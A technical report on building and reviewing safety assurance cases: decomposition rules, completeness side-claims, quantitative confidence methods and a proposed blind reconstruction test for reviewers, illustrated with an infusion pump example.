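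This is harder to judge when several claims support the parent. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by Michael Holloway in which a teenager, Jon, asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The father wants an assurance case for the claim that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway supports that claim with four sub-claims: Tim meets the legal requirements, he has not had an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is likely to make him drive less safely than usual.

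Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a substitution of four properties the father can observe for one he cannot. A clean record is a sign of safe driving rather than a part of it, as safe driving at night would be. The father therefore needs a reason to believe that young men with these four properties generally drive safely. Bloomfield and Rushby would look for it in the statistics and risk factors from specialist work on young drivers. They also mention another way to see the example, in which a hazard analysis identifies the four topics as hazards that young male drivers pose.

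An author can recognise a real decomposition by deleting a sub-claim and checking whether part of the parent claim loses its support. Without "right patient", nothing in the infusion pump argument concerns a drug going to the wrong person, so that part of the parent claim is unsupported. If Holloway deletes the claim about Tim's reputation, the other three still concern all of Tim's driving, but the father has less reason to trust him. In a calculation, deleting a sub-claim usually leaves no result, because nobody can work out a dose from the rate alone.

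Evidence incorporation starts from an observation or analysis, such as a test report, instead of another claim. As in the earlier reliability testing example, the claim directly above the evidence should describe only the measurement, such as 500 test doses within 10 per cent of the setting. A substitution then leads to the claim that the pump will deliver accurate doses on the ward.

Authors also tend to merge a substitution with the decomposition below it. To show that a pump is safe, for example, an author may go directly to claims that it meets requirement 1, requirement 2 and so on. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate the two steps in their templates for autonomous systems. They first replace the claim that an object has a property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. They support the side-claim that these two claims are equivalent by arguing that the requirements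 are well defined, complete and valid. The author can then divide the new claim by requirement. An author who merges the steps can easily show that the list contains every requirement in the specification but forget to check whether the specification itself is good enough.

### Theories

Many safety cases need the same kinds of step, and justifying them from scratch each time would be wasteful. In Assurance 2.0, a "theory" is a self-contained account of an assurance method or a type of system, together with the argument for relying on it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of modified condition/decision coverage, a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. A theory of this method would cover how engineers test this way, why it is useful, what can go wrong and what claims the results can support, such as the claim that the code contains no unintended functions.

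An author who cites a theory has to show that it is credible, that it suits the system and that the engineers applied it properly. Evidence for these side-claims may include who reviewed the theory and where others have used it.

Some theories come with a template, a piece of argument with blanks for the author to fill in. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples has the top claim "requirements for x are correct" and relies on tools for CLEAR, a requirements notation from the engineering company Honeywell. The author replaces x with the name of a system, such as the safety monitor on a drone. Before anything else, the author should check that the engineers wrote the requirements in CLEAR, since the theory is useless otherwise. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of side-claim a precondition.

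They compare their templates to subroutines in a program, and most other people's to macros. A macro copies its text into each place it is used, so reviewers would have to assess the argument again in every new case. A subroutine stays in one place, so experts can assess it once, and the reviewers of a particular case can concentrate on whether the author chose the right theory and used it correctly.

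A theory of drug infusion could give every pump manufacturer the same list of ways delivery can differ from a prescription, along with the reasons for believing the list is complete. More experts would examine that list than any one manufacturer's safety case, but a mistake in it would spread to every case that relied on it. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes that standards bodies publish theories instead of guidelines. A theory would include the explicit rationale that DO-178C lacks.

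### What to divide

The choice of dimension determines what the side-claim must establish. The table compares six common dimensions.

| Dimension | What the side-claim must establish |
|---|---|
| Component | The list includes every component and connection, and the whole has the property if each component has it |
| Hazard | The developers have identified every credible hazard, and the argument considers hazards in combination as well as singly |
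| Phase of use | The phases and the transitions between them cover the whole period, and nothing carried over from one phase causes harm in another |
| Property | The listed properties together amount to the parent property, and one system can have them all at the same settings |
| Requirement | A system that meets all the requirements has the parent property |
| Causal pathway | Harm cannot occur by any other route, and the measures that block one route do not open another |

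A split by component is the easiest to show complete, because the author can compare the list of components with the design. But the claim must also be one that holds for the whole system whenever it holds for every component. This is true of "contains no latex" but not of "does not overheat", because a motor and a battery that each stay cool on a bench may overheat when they share a case.

A list of hazards has roughly the opposite strengths. Each entry is already about harm, so the author does not need to explain how facts about motors and batteries add up to a claim about patients. However, the author has no drawing of all the hazards to check the list against. An author who struggles to support one side-claim can therefore try splitting along another dimension, but may trade a problem with interactions for one with completeness.

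Phases can be complete by definition, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's example of past, present and future. But a list of the phases of a pump's use can be incomplete, such as one that includes loading, programming, infusing and disconnecting but omits cleaning and repair. Effects may also carry over from one phase to the next, for instance when drug left in the tube after one infusion enters the patient at the start of the next infusion.

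Splitting by causal pathway suits a parent claim that something does not happen. An overdose might result from a typing error, a software fault or a badly seated syringe, and the author could claim separately that the design blocks each route. The author would also have to consider side effects, since a second confirmation screen may catch typing errors but delay an urgent dose.

Authors often use different dimensions at different levels. The infusion pump argument could divide "not too much" by causal pathway, and then the claim about software faults by component. Each level needs its own rule and its own side-claim. If an author mixes dimensions within one level, for example by listing "not too much" next to "the software is reliable", no single rule produces both.

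### Generating rules and list-based rules

"Over all identified hazards" is probably the most familiar decomposition rule. It is clear, and anyone with the hazard log can derive the sub-claims by copying out the log. But if the developers missed a hazard, the copied sub-claims will omit it too and still match the author's exactly.

To apply the infusion pump rule, which does not depend on an existing list, a person has to think about what a prescription specifies and how delivery could depart from each part of it. Two people may produce different sub-claims, and the author can learn from the difference. A generating rule like this therefore lets people check completeness, whereas a list-based rule only lets them check that the author copied the list correctly.

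This does not make list-based rules wrong. A serious hazard analysis may take a team months and fill several volumes, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping it out of the argument. The argument uses the resulting list and cites evidence that a competent team followed accepted practice, so it depends on how the team made the list. They would judge a hazard analysis by the method's historical record, the reasons behind the method and the team's diligence, rather than by the number of hazards it found. All of this is evidence about the process, and a good team with a good method can still miss a hazard. The author can help by stating the rule the team used. If the team asked the same set of questions about every function of the pump, a reviewer who has those questions can ask them again.

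Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, propose a fixed scheme for generating the structure of a case. They divide development into requirements engineering, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. They then divide each of these into the stages of its life cycle, and examine each stage under six headings taken from quality control in manufacturing: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Chen and colleagues criticise the 2021 templates for autonomous systems because they lack a universal scheme of this kind, and present their own as a way to ensure comprehensive coverage.

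Two teams that follow this scheme will produce the same headings, which should make their cases easier to compare and any empty heading obvious. But a heading such as "machine" does not determine which claims an author should write under it, so each heading needs a further rule. The scheme also divides the work of developing a vehicle, while the parent claim is about the vehicle itself, so an author would need a side-claim that a vehicle is safe if its developers do all this work well.

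### "And" and "or"

Sub-claims are better joined with "and", even when a system has a backup. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a system with two redundant subsystems, A and B, which is safe as long as either works. If the parent claim were supported by "A is working or B is working", an author could treat the two halves as alternatives and argue only about A, even though nobody knows in advance which subsystem will be working. A and B might also interfere with each other when both are running.

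Bloomfield and colleagues instead join three sub-claims with "and": both are working, A alone is working, and B alone is working. Taken literally, these contradict each other, so they must be shorthand for the conditional claims that the system is safe when both work, when only A works, and when only B works. The author can establish all three, and also needs a side-claim that excludes the case in which neither works.

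Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend "and" when an author has two separate arguments for one claim and offers the second in case the assessors dislike the first. "Or" is tempting here too, but it would let the author complete the first argument and leave the second empty, which defeats the purpose of having two.

They know of only one appropriate use of a disjunctive decomposition (one that uses "or") to support a claim, which is in a template that covers several designs. In their example, a light bulb will last long enough if it is an LED or if its label guarantees 10,000 hours. Anyone who uses the template knows which kind of bulb they have and completes only that branch.

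Disjunctive decomposition is more useful in an argument against a claim. By De Morgan's law, "not all of the sub-claims are true" is equivalent to "at least one of them is false", so a critic need only show that one sub-claim is false. But the schema makes the sub-claims sufficient for the parent claim, and they may not be necessary. A dose 12 per cent above the prescription would make "not too much" false without necessarily harming anyone. The critic would have removed the author's support for the parent claim without showing that the drug does serious harm. For one false sub-claim to refute the parent, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, the parent would have to be true if and only if all the sub-claims are.

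The defender of a claim has no such shortcut. In eliminative argumentation, the author starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. To refute "the bulb is faulty, or the switch is faulty, or the wiring is faulty", the author has to refute all three and show that the light can't fail in any other way, which is the completeness side-claim again.

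### Steps a machine can check

If an author writes the claims in formal logic, a program can check the entailment. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) defines a formal language for assurance cases based on GSN. In this language, a step is sound if the parent goal is true whenever all its sub-goals are true. This is the same as the schema, with any side-claim counted as a sub-goal.

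One of their examples uses the relation "precedes". Event a precedes event b if b never occurs unless a has occurred first. The parent goal is that a precedes b in a model of a system. A third event, c, splits this goal into two sub-goals: a precedes c, and c precedes b. If b occurs, c must have occurred first, and a must have occurred before c, so a precedes b. For the infusion pump, a could be a check of the patient's identity, c the unlocking of the pump, and b the start of an infusion.

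This step needs no side-claim because it follows from the meaning of "precedes". Murphy and colleagues call it a decomposition, as they do every step from sub-goals to a goal, but among the CAE blocks it is closer to a calculation or proof. The step doesn't divide the parent into parts, so there is no list of parts to show is complete.

Their domain decomposition template is a real division. The parent goal is that every member of a set S has some property. The author chooses sets X1 to Xn and writes one sub-goal for each, stating that all its members have the property. The template is valid on one condition:

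S ⊆ X1 ∪ X2 ∪ … ∪ Xn

This means that every member of S belongs to at least one of the chosen sets. Every member of S therefore has the property, because the sub-goal for each set establishes the property for everything in that set. The condition is a completeness side-claim in mathematical form. It allows the sets to overlap and to include things outside S, so an author can divide doses into "up to 50 ml" and "50 ml and above" even though 50 ml belongs to both.

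The template does not require a side-claim about interactions, because the parent goal is only about individual members of S. "Every dose is within 10 per cent of the prescribed dose" is a goal of this kind, but "The drug delivered does not seriously harm the patient" is not, because doses that are each acceptable could be harmful together.

The direction of the condition is crucial. *PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, reverses it, requiring the chosen sets to lie within S. An author could satisfy that version by checking only the doses given on Tuesdays. The 2025 article states the condition correctly. The earlier work also used Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof is correct. Lean could not have accepted a proof of the template with the condition reversed, because the result would be false. The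 mistake is therefore presumably in the printed explanation, which most people would read but Lean does not check.

With Murphy and colleagues' method, the argument can also cover how a list was made. Suppose the parent goal is that the system reaches a safe state after any alarm. A program searches the model for alarm states, and the author writes a sub-goal for each one it finds. Two more sub-goals state that the search query describes exactly the alarm states and that the program returns exactly the states that match the query. An error in the query or the program could leave an alarm off the list. An ordinary list-based rule would leave these two claims unstated, but here the author has to provide evidence for both.

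Even so, the check leaves much unverified. Murphy and colleagues treat the text of a strategy as a label with no logical content, so a program would accept a sound step with a nonsensical explanation. They also assume that somebody can decide whether a piece of evidence is adequate for its goal. Finally, the proof is about a model, which may leave out something the real pump does.

The formal claim may also differ from what the author meant. In the infusion pump example, one check of the patient's identity on Monday morning would satisfy "the identity check precedes the infusion" for every infusion that week, because the formula only requires that a check happened at some earlier time. The hospital presumably wants a new check before each infusion. The transitivity proof is correct for either requirement, if the author states that requirement properly, but a program cannot tell which one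 the hospital needs.

*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) shows how an author can record this limit. Its assurance case for Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area, includes a machine-checked proof of a formal security property, along with the name of the person who carried it out and the version of the theorem prover. The case also includes, as an assumption, the claim that the formal property correctly expresses the original security requirement. Someone who understands the requirement still has to judge whether this assumption is true. A formal version of the infusion pump argument would likewise pass its check with the completeness of the five sub-claims as one of its premises.

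## How doubts about the sub-claims and the split add up

A program can check that the five sub-claims and the side-claim for the infusion pump entail the parent claim, but an assessor may still be unsure whether each of these six claims is true. In this section, doubt about a claim means one minus the probability a person gives it. Someone who is 99 per cent confident that the patient receives the right drug has a doubt of 0.01 about that sub-claim. These probabilities measure belief, so two assessors with the same evidence may reasonably give different figures.

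### The sum-of-doubts bound

In a deductive step, the parent claim P can be false only if at least one of the sub-claims C1 to Cn, or the side-claim S, is false. The doubt about P is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one of them is false. That probability is no greater than the sum of the separate doubts, because the sum counts a situation twice if two claims are false in it. Writing d for doubt:

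d(P) ≤ d(C1) + d(C2) + … + d(Cn) + d(S)

Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation the "sum of doubts". It holds whether or not the claims are independent.

Suppose an assessor has a doubt of 0.01 about each of the pump's five sub-claims and 0.03 about the side-claim, taking its two parts together. The doubt about the parent is then at most 5 × 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.08. If the author had not written down the side-claim, the assessor would add only the five doubts and get 0.05. That figure limits the chance that at least one of the five sub-claims is false, but it doesn't limit the doubt about the parent, because the five sub-claims do not entail the parent by themselves.

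If the six claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.97, or about 0.078. This is close to the sum of the doubts, 0.08, because two of the claims are rarely false together. The gap widens as doubts grow. With five sub-claims and a side-claim at 90 per cent confidence each, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a confidence of 0.53 by multiplying the confidences and 0.40 by adding the doubts. Doubts can also overlap, since an engineer who misunderstands how nurses use the pump may be wrong about several sub-claims at once. In the extreme case, the chance that at least one claim is false would be only 0.03, the largest single doubt. The parent may also be true when a sub-claim is false, so 0.08 is an upper limit on the doubt about the parent and could be far too high.

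The ceiling becomes useless in a large safety case. When a lower step supports a sub-claim, the doubt about that sub-claim is itself a sum, so the ceiling for the top claim is the sum of the doubts about all the evidence and assumptions at the bottom. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, collected the sizes of six published cases, which averaged 370 nodes, 110 of them evidence. A doubt of 0.01 about each piece of evidence would add up to 1.1, and a ceiling above 1 rules nothing out. Bringing the sum down to 0.05 would require an average doubt below 0.0005, which is finer than most people can judge.

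Longer arguments are not necessarily weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, for more critical aircraft software, the DO-178C guidelines require an intermediate set of detailed requirements between the high-level requirements and the code. This adds more evidence that could be doubted, but two small steps may be so much easier to justify than one large one that the total doubt falls.

### Doubt about a claim and a failure rate inside it

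The claim "The pump seriously harms a patient in at most 1 in 10,000 infusions" contains a probability that describes the pump. An assessor might be 92 per cent confident that the claim is true. That confidence describes the assessor's belief, so more evidence can change it without any change to the pump.

Confusing doubt about a safety case with the failure rate it claims can make a safety target look absurd. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that a catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft must be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. Nobody's doubt about a safety case is as small as one in a billion, and a billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failure, there is roughly an even chance that it will run for another n without failure. If they were already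 95 per cent confident that it had no critical faults, they can expect about ten times as many failure-free hours. Ordinary levels of confidence, combined with testing and gradually accumulating service, can therefore support a claim about a tiny failure rate.

The two kinds of probability also combine when someone estimates overall risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use this formula:

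R = p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₂

Here p is the confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk without the argument. Suppose the risk of serious harm is 1 in 10,000 infusions if the pump argument is correct and 1 in 100 otherwise. With p at 0.92, R is about 9 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. An assessor who overlooked the side-claim and used 0.95 would get about 6 in 10,000.

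### Apportioning a risk budget

Failure rates add up in a similar way. Suppose the parent claim allows serious harm in at most 1 in 10,000 infusions, and each of the five sub-claims allows its own kind of failure in 1 in 10,000. Even if all five sub-claims were certain to be true, 5 in 10,000 infusions could go wrong, so the sub-claims cannot support the parent by themselves. The author could keep these allowances by showing that at most one in five failures causes serious harm, but that further claim needs its own evidence.

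Otherwise, the author has to divide the parent's budget of 1 in 10,000 among the sub-claims. An equal division gives each sub-claim 1 in 50,000 and leaves nothing for failures the author has not thought of. The invented budget below keeps a reserve and divides the rest unevenly, since some failures are harder to prevent than others.

| Kind of failure | Allowance per million infusions |
|---|---|
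| Wrong drug | 10 |
| Too much | 25 |
| Too little | 20 |
| Wrong time | 25 |
| Wrong patient | 10 |
| Anything else, including harmful combinations of small deviations | 10 |
| Total | 100 |

The last allowance turns the side-claim into a claim about a rate. The author now has to show that delivery goes wrong in an unlisted way in at most 10 infusions per million, rather than never. This is more realistic but not necessarily easier to support, because nobody can test directly for an unknown kind of failure. All the allowances must also use the same unit. The author cannot add a rate per hour for the software to a rate per infusion for the syringe without stating how long an infusion lasts.

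Assessors can also exceed a budget by approving small risks one at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the warnings left after a program has analysed software for faults, each of which a person must judge to be a real fault or a false alarm. The risk from one wrong judgement may be below the threshold for concern, but the risks add up: "10 might be OK, but not 100". A reviewer who compares each risk separately with the whole threshold could be right that each of the 100 is below it and still approve too much risk in total. Bloomfield and Rushby call such risks "minor" and accept them only if somebody has shown that their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.

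### Why one formula does not fit every split

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences for every decomposition. They now consider both too pessimistic for general use, because neither calculation accounts for why an argument has several sub-claims. In their new method, a concern is a situation in which the parent claim would be false, and each sub-claim removes some of the concerns. Confidence in the parent depends on how the removed concerns overlap.

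The table gives their results for three sub-claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, before any allowance for the side-claim. In the cumulative case, confidence is 0.89 in the second sub-claim and 0.95 in the third, given that the earlier ones are true. In the partitioned case, the sub-claims cover 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the concerns.

| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
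|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, and independent | Product of confidences | 0.612 |
| Cumulative: each builds on the ones before | Product of conditional confidences | 0.761 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate share of the concerns | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| Containment: one covers everything the others cover | Largest confidence | 0.90 |
| Diverse: each supports the same conclusion independently | One minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

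The diverse case applies when, for example, testing and static analysis (examining code without running it) both support the claim that a program has no unreachable code. If the doubt is 0.05 for testing and 0.10 for static analysis, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which gives 99.5 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply this by the confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90 per cent, the result falls to 89.5 per cent. This is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone, although adding a redundant method does not weaken the first. The result is therefore better read as a cautious minimum than as an estimate.

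This kind of redundancy is the containment case, for example when two reports analyse the same test data and the shorter one adds nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for it except as a conservative limit when an author cannot show that diverse sub-claims are independent.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a cumulative case in which the parent claim is that the developer takes a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. Monitoring must detect a new kind of cyberattack within one day, staff must update the safety case within five more days, and they must take the system offline within one more day. The estimated confidences were 48, 81 and 56 per cent. The doubts add up to more than 100 per cent, so the sum-of-doubts method gives the parent claim a confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gives about 22 per cent. Multiplication is correct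 here because each estimate assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

The partitioned case matters most for safety arguments, because Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to splits over hazards and components. In their example, one hazard alone accounts for 60 per cent of the risk, another alone for 30 per cent, and everything else, including both hazards together, for 10 per cent. If confidence in the three sub-claims is 90, 95 and 80 per cent respectively, the average weighted by share of risk is 90.5 per cent. Including a side-claim held with 99 per cent confidence reduces this to 89.6 per cent.

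An average is reasonable if exactly one of the three situations will arise and the question is whether the system will cope with it, but misleading if the parent claim requires the system to be safe in all three. Nobody can consistently be 90.5 per cent confident that three things are all true while being only 80 per cent confident of one of them. For the infusion pump, equal weights would give a confidence of 0.99 × 0.97, and so a doubt of about 0.04, half the sum-of-doubts bound. The doubt would still be 0.04 if the author listed fifty sub-claims instead of five. An author who wants a guarantee for a deductive step should therefore use the bound, and anyone who reports an average should say what it is an average of.

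### A compositional semantics of confidence

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed mathematical meaning for each part of a GSN diagram. The method is compositional because confidence in a claim depends only on whatever is directly attached to it and on the links between them. It uses Subjective Logic, in which an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. An assessor can therefore record uncertainty when they have no idea whether a hazard log is complete, and disbelief when they have reason to think it incomplete.

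The argument's author first classifies each strategy. If a strategy divides a claim into parts that must all be true, the method combines the opinions about those parts by a form of multiplication. It uses a different operation for alternative ways of satisfying a claim, and for several sources of evidence for the same claim. Every link then needs two more opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if the premise is false. Herd and colleagues regard this pair as the link's warrant.

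In the worked example, each link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true. Even with complete belief in every piece of evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86. The remaining 0.14 is uncertainty that comes entirely from the inference steps, so a method that scored only the evidence would miss it.

One claim in the same example has no evidence at all. This doesn't lower belief in its parent, because Herd and colleagues treat the claim as extra support and the parent already has other support. If they had treated it as a necessary part, belief in the parent would have dropped sharply. Misclassifying a strategy can therefore make a branch with no evidence look harmless.

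Herd and colleagues acknowledge that some of their operations assume independent evidence, an assumption that often fails when several measurements use one dataset or one AI model. People also have to supply more opinions about links as the argument grows.

### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve techniques for NASA. The proposers had usually offered a single example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, changed some of the details, and checked whether the results were still plausible. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. They could not test the other three this way because the papers on them did not contain a suitable example to vary.

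In one counterexample, an argument divides the safety of a system over two hazards, with a side-claim that the hazard list is complete. With the original 85 per cent confidence in that side-claim, the technique gave about 89.5 per cent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the side-claim to 0.01 per cent, the result fell only to 86.4 per cent. With other techniques, many strong sub-claims masked a single very weak one. Some results also depended on how finely the argument was divided. Two sub-claims at 95 and 50 per cent have an average of 72.5 per cent, but replacing the stronger one with ten narrower claims at 95 per cent raises the average to 90.9 per cent.

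Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone recommends using them to help justify putting a critical system into service. They would want controlled experiments or historical studies, because a worked example cannot show that a method is usually right.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the techniques fail because they use probability to decide whether an argument is sound as well as how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors judge soundness first, so they would reject an argument with a very weak sub-claim or an almost certainly incomplete hazard list before calculating anything. The new method also multiplies confidence in the combined sub-claims by confidence in the side-claim. In the two-hazard example, where confidence in the combined sub-claims is 90 per cent, the result is 76.5 per cent if confidence in the list is 85 per cent,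 and 0.009 per cent if it is 0.01 per cent.

This answers the counterexample about the hazard list. Their reply about finer division is less convincing. They call the example contrived and argue that if someone divides a test campaign into ten parts, each part justifies less confidence than the whole. That is true of evidence, but a claim about one hazard is at least as likely to be true as a claim about that hazard and nine others. Fixed weights solve the problem better, because if the ten narrower claims share the weight of the claim they replace, the average stays at 72.5 per cent.

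Judging soundness first also works only if the assessor notices the weak sub-claim, and an assessor may well accept one that has 80 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a yes-or-no judgement does not show whether a claim is strong or barely acceptable, and they regard this as a reason to calculate confidence afterwards. They do not provide the experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

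### Using the arithmetic when the inputs are judgements

People's estimates of confidence are unsteady. In one of the few experiments that Graydon and Holloway found, 31 master's students assessed steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When a student assessed the same conclusion twice with the same premise ratings, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. An assessor who writes 0.03 for the pump's side-claim might write 0.05 next month.

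Avoiding numbers does not remove the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. They also recall that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, although engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. People can use a number to clarify what they mean, but this does not make up for missing knowledge.

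The arithmetic is more reliable for comparisons than for absolute values. If the doubt about the pump's side-claim could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10, the bound is between 0.06 and 0.15, and an honest assessor would report that range. Halving the doubt about one sub-claim lowers the original bound from 0.08 to 0.075, while halving the doubt about the side-claim lowers it to 0.065. If both cost the same, the developer should fund a better search for missing failures before more tests of the right-drug claim.

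Bloomfield and Rushby similarly use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how the probabilities of several claims depend on one another. Using numbers that they admit were "plucked from the air", they found that an incorrect system had a 33 per cent chance of passing its tests. Much of this risk came from the test oracle, which the original argument had assumed was correct. Requiring a more testable specification reduced the chance to 13 per cent. Even with invented numbers, the exercise revealed an assumption that needed support.

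The calculations also take time. Diemert and Weber estimate that three quantitative methods would need between 13 and 26 hours for a case of about 350 nodes. They assume five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step, but did not time anyone. Thirty seconds is very little for deciding whether a split is complete, so an author who has not already examined the side-claims may need longer.

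An assessor can also work backwards from the decision. Suppose the hospital will accept a doubt of at most 0.05 about the parent claim. The doubts about the five sub-claims, at 0.01 each, already add up to that limit. Even a very good argument for the side-claim would leave some doubt, which would put the bound above the limit, so the developer would also have to strengthen the evidence for the sub-claims or show that the doubts overlap.

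## How a reviewer derives the sub-claims independently

The doubt of 0.03 about the infusion pump's side-claim was one assessor's judgement. A reviewer can test it by deriving the sub-claims from the parent claim and the decomposition rule before seeing the author's version, and then comparing the two sets. The author needs to know about any sub-claim that only the reviewer has, because the author may have missed something or the two of them may have understood the rule differently.

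This is a reconstruction test, and it has five steps:

1. A coordinator gives the reviewers the parent claim, its definitions, a description of the system and the decomposition rule, and withholds the rest of the argument.
2. Two or more reviewers separately write down the sub-claims that they think follow from the rule.
3. The coordinator matches the reviewers' sub-claims with the author's by meaning.
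4. The reviewers and the author sort each difference by its cause.
5. They decide whether to repair the rule, the sub-claims or the parent claim.

The name and the full sequence are this report's proposal, not an established method, but most of the steps have precedents in documented practice.

### Why the reviewer derives before reading

People have trouble thinking of what is missing from a list while they are looking at it. In "Fault Trees" (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, including a branch for "all other problems", and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people saw a version with several of the main branches removed. They gave "all other problems" a higher share than people who saw the full diagram, but the increase was much less than it should have been to cover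 the missing branches. Professional mechanics made much the same mistake.

A reviewer who begins by reading the pump's five sub-claims may suggest better wording for one of them without ever thinking of a sixth. Psychologists call this "anchoring", the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion a person meets.

Confirmation bias is a separate problem. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) describes it as a tendency to seek out and remember information that fits what a person already believes. An author who believes the pump is safe will naturally collect evidence for the five sub-claims instead of looking for other sub-claims. The guidance also describes "disconfirmation bias", in which people examine unwelcome evidence strictly but accept welcome evidence with little scrutiny. A reviewer who has accepted the author's list may demand strong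 reasons for adding a sixth sub-claim, even though they asked for none for the original five.

The working group advises people to ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?" because "Am I right?" tends to attract answers only from those who agree. In a reconstruction test, the coordinator asks neither question, since the reviewers do not yet know the author's answer.

*Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System* (Gao, Karpati and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the usual way of building a safety case adds to the problem. The safety case writer divides claims from the top down, but the reasoning runs upwards from the evidence. At each split the writer has to assume what the lower levels will contain, and may later be too quick to judge that a piece of evidence supports the claim already written for it.

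Reviewers can also fall into group-think, settling on a view because the others seem to share it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) therefore recommends individual assessment followed by group discussion. The discussion is still useful because one person's suggestion may prompt another's, but it should come after everyone has written something down.

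### What comes from documented practice

In the first stage of Tim Kelly's four-stage review method, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adopted in its GSN standard, the reviewer reads the argument to identify its claims, strategies, assumptions and evidence. The reviewer then checks the argument's form, which can reveal circular arguments, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear role. In the third stage, the reviewer considers whether the author has explained enough, and may ask for a fuller account of an inference before continuing. The reviewer judges whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion only in the last stage, "argument criticism and defeat". The working group adds an audit to confirm that the evidence exists and supports the claims that cite it.

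Reviewers check completeness in the last stage, as part of coverage. The standard gives the example of a conclusion about all hazards with evidence for only some of the known ones. A reviewer can find that fault by comparing the known hazards with those the evidence covers, but an unknown hazard is on neither list. The working group acknowledges that a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice what an argument omits. By this stage, the reviewer has also read the author's list several times.

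The closest precedent for the full test comes from Gao and colleagues, who studied the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They proposed that an assessor write a second safety case to help evaluate the applicant's. However, the assessor chooses a different top claim, aimed at a particular concern, and works from the applicant's documents, so the second case is not a blind derivation of the first. Gao and colleagues also suggest checking whether a failure analysis is complete by having independent experts review it or an independent team apply a different accepted method.

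Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for one of its AI models. They recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, compare their findings with the developer's analysis, and assess the effect of any differences. They give similar advice about other judgements, such as which parts of the case are weakest. They did not run a blind test themselves, since all six team members read the case before brainstorming routes to harm as a group.

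The table separates these precedents from what the reconstruction test adds to them.

| Part of the test | Precedent | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Checking coverage | The last stage of Kelly's method | The reviewer compares the author's list with one made beforehand |
| Doing one's own analysis | Barrett and colleagues on routes to harm, Gao and colleagues on the second safety case | The reviewer starts from the author's parent claim and rule |
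| Working separately first | Barrett and colleagues on individual assessment | The coordinator withholds the sub-claims until the lists are finished |
| Dealing with differences | Barrett and colleagues on assessing their effect | Five kinds of difference and three possible repairs |
| Measuring overlap | Statistical methods from ecology and software inspection | Their application to sub-claims |

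The review guidance in the GSN standard has no step in which a reviewer derives the sub-claims before reading them. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) summarises three other manual methods for reviewing assurance cases, and none of the summaries includes such a step. An industry-specific standard or a company's internal procedure might still prescribe the full test.

### Preparing the reviewers' material

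For the pump, the reviewers receive the parent claim that the drug delivered does not seriously harm the patient, the claim's definitions and setting, a description of the pump, and the rule to write one claim for every way delivery can differ from the prescription. The coordinator withholds the sub-claims, the side-claims, the evidence and everything below them in the diagram.

The reviewers must not see the side-claims, because a sentence such as "these five are the only differences" would reveal how many to look for. The limits of 10 per cent and 30 minutes would also show that the author had considered dose and time. The coordinator should check the system description for similar clues, such as a heading about patient identity checks or a list of test reports.

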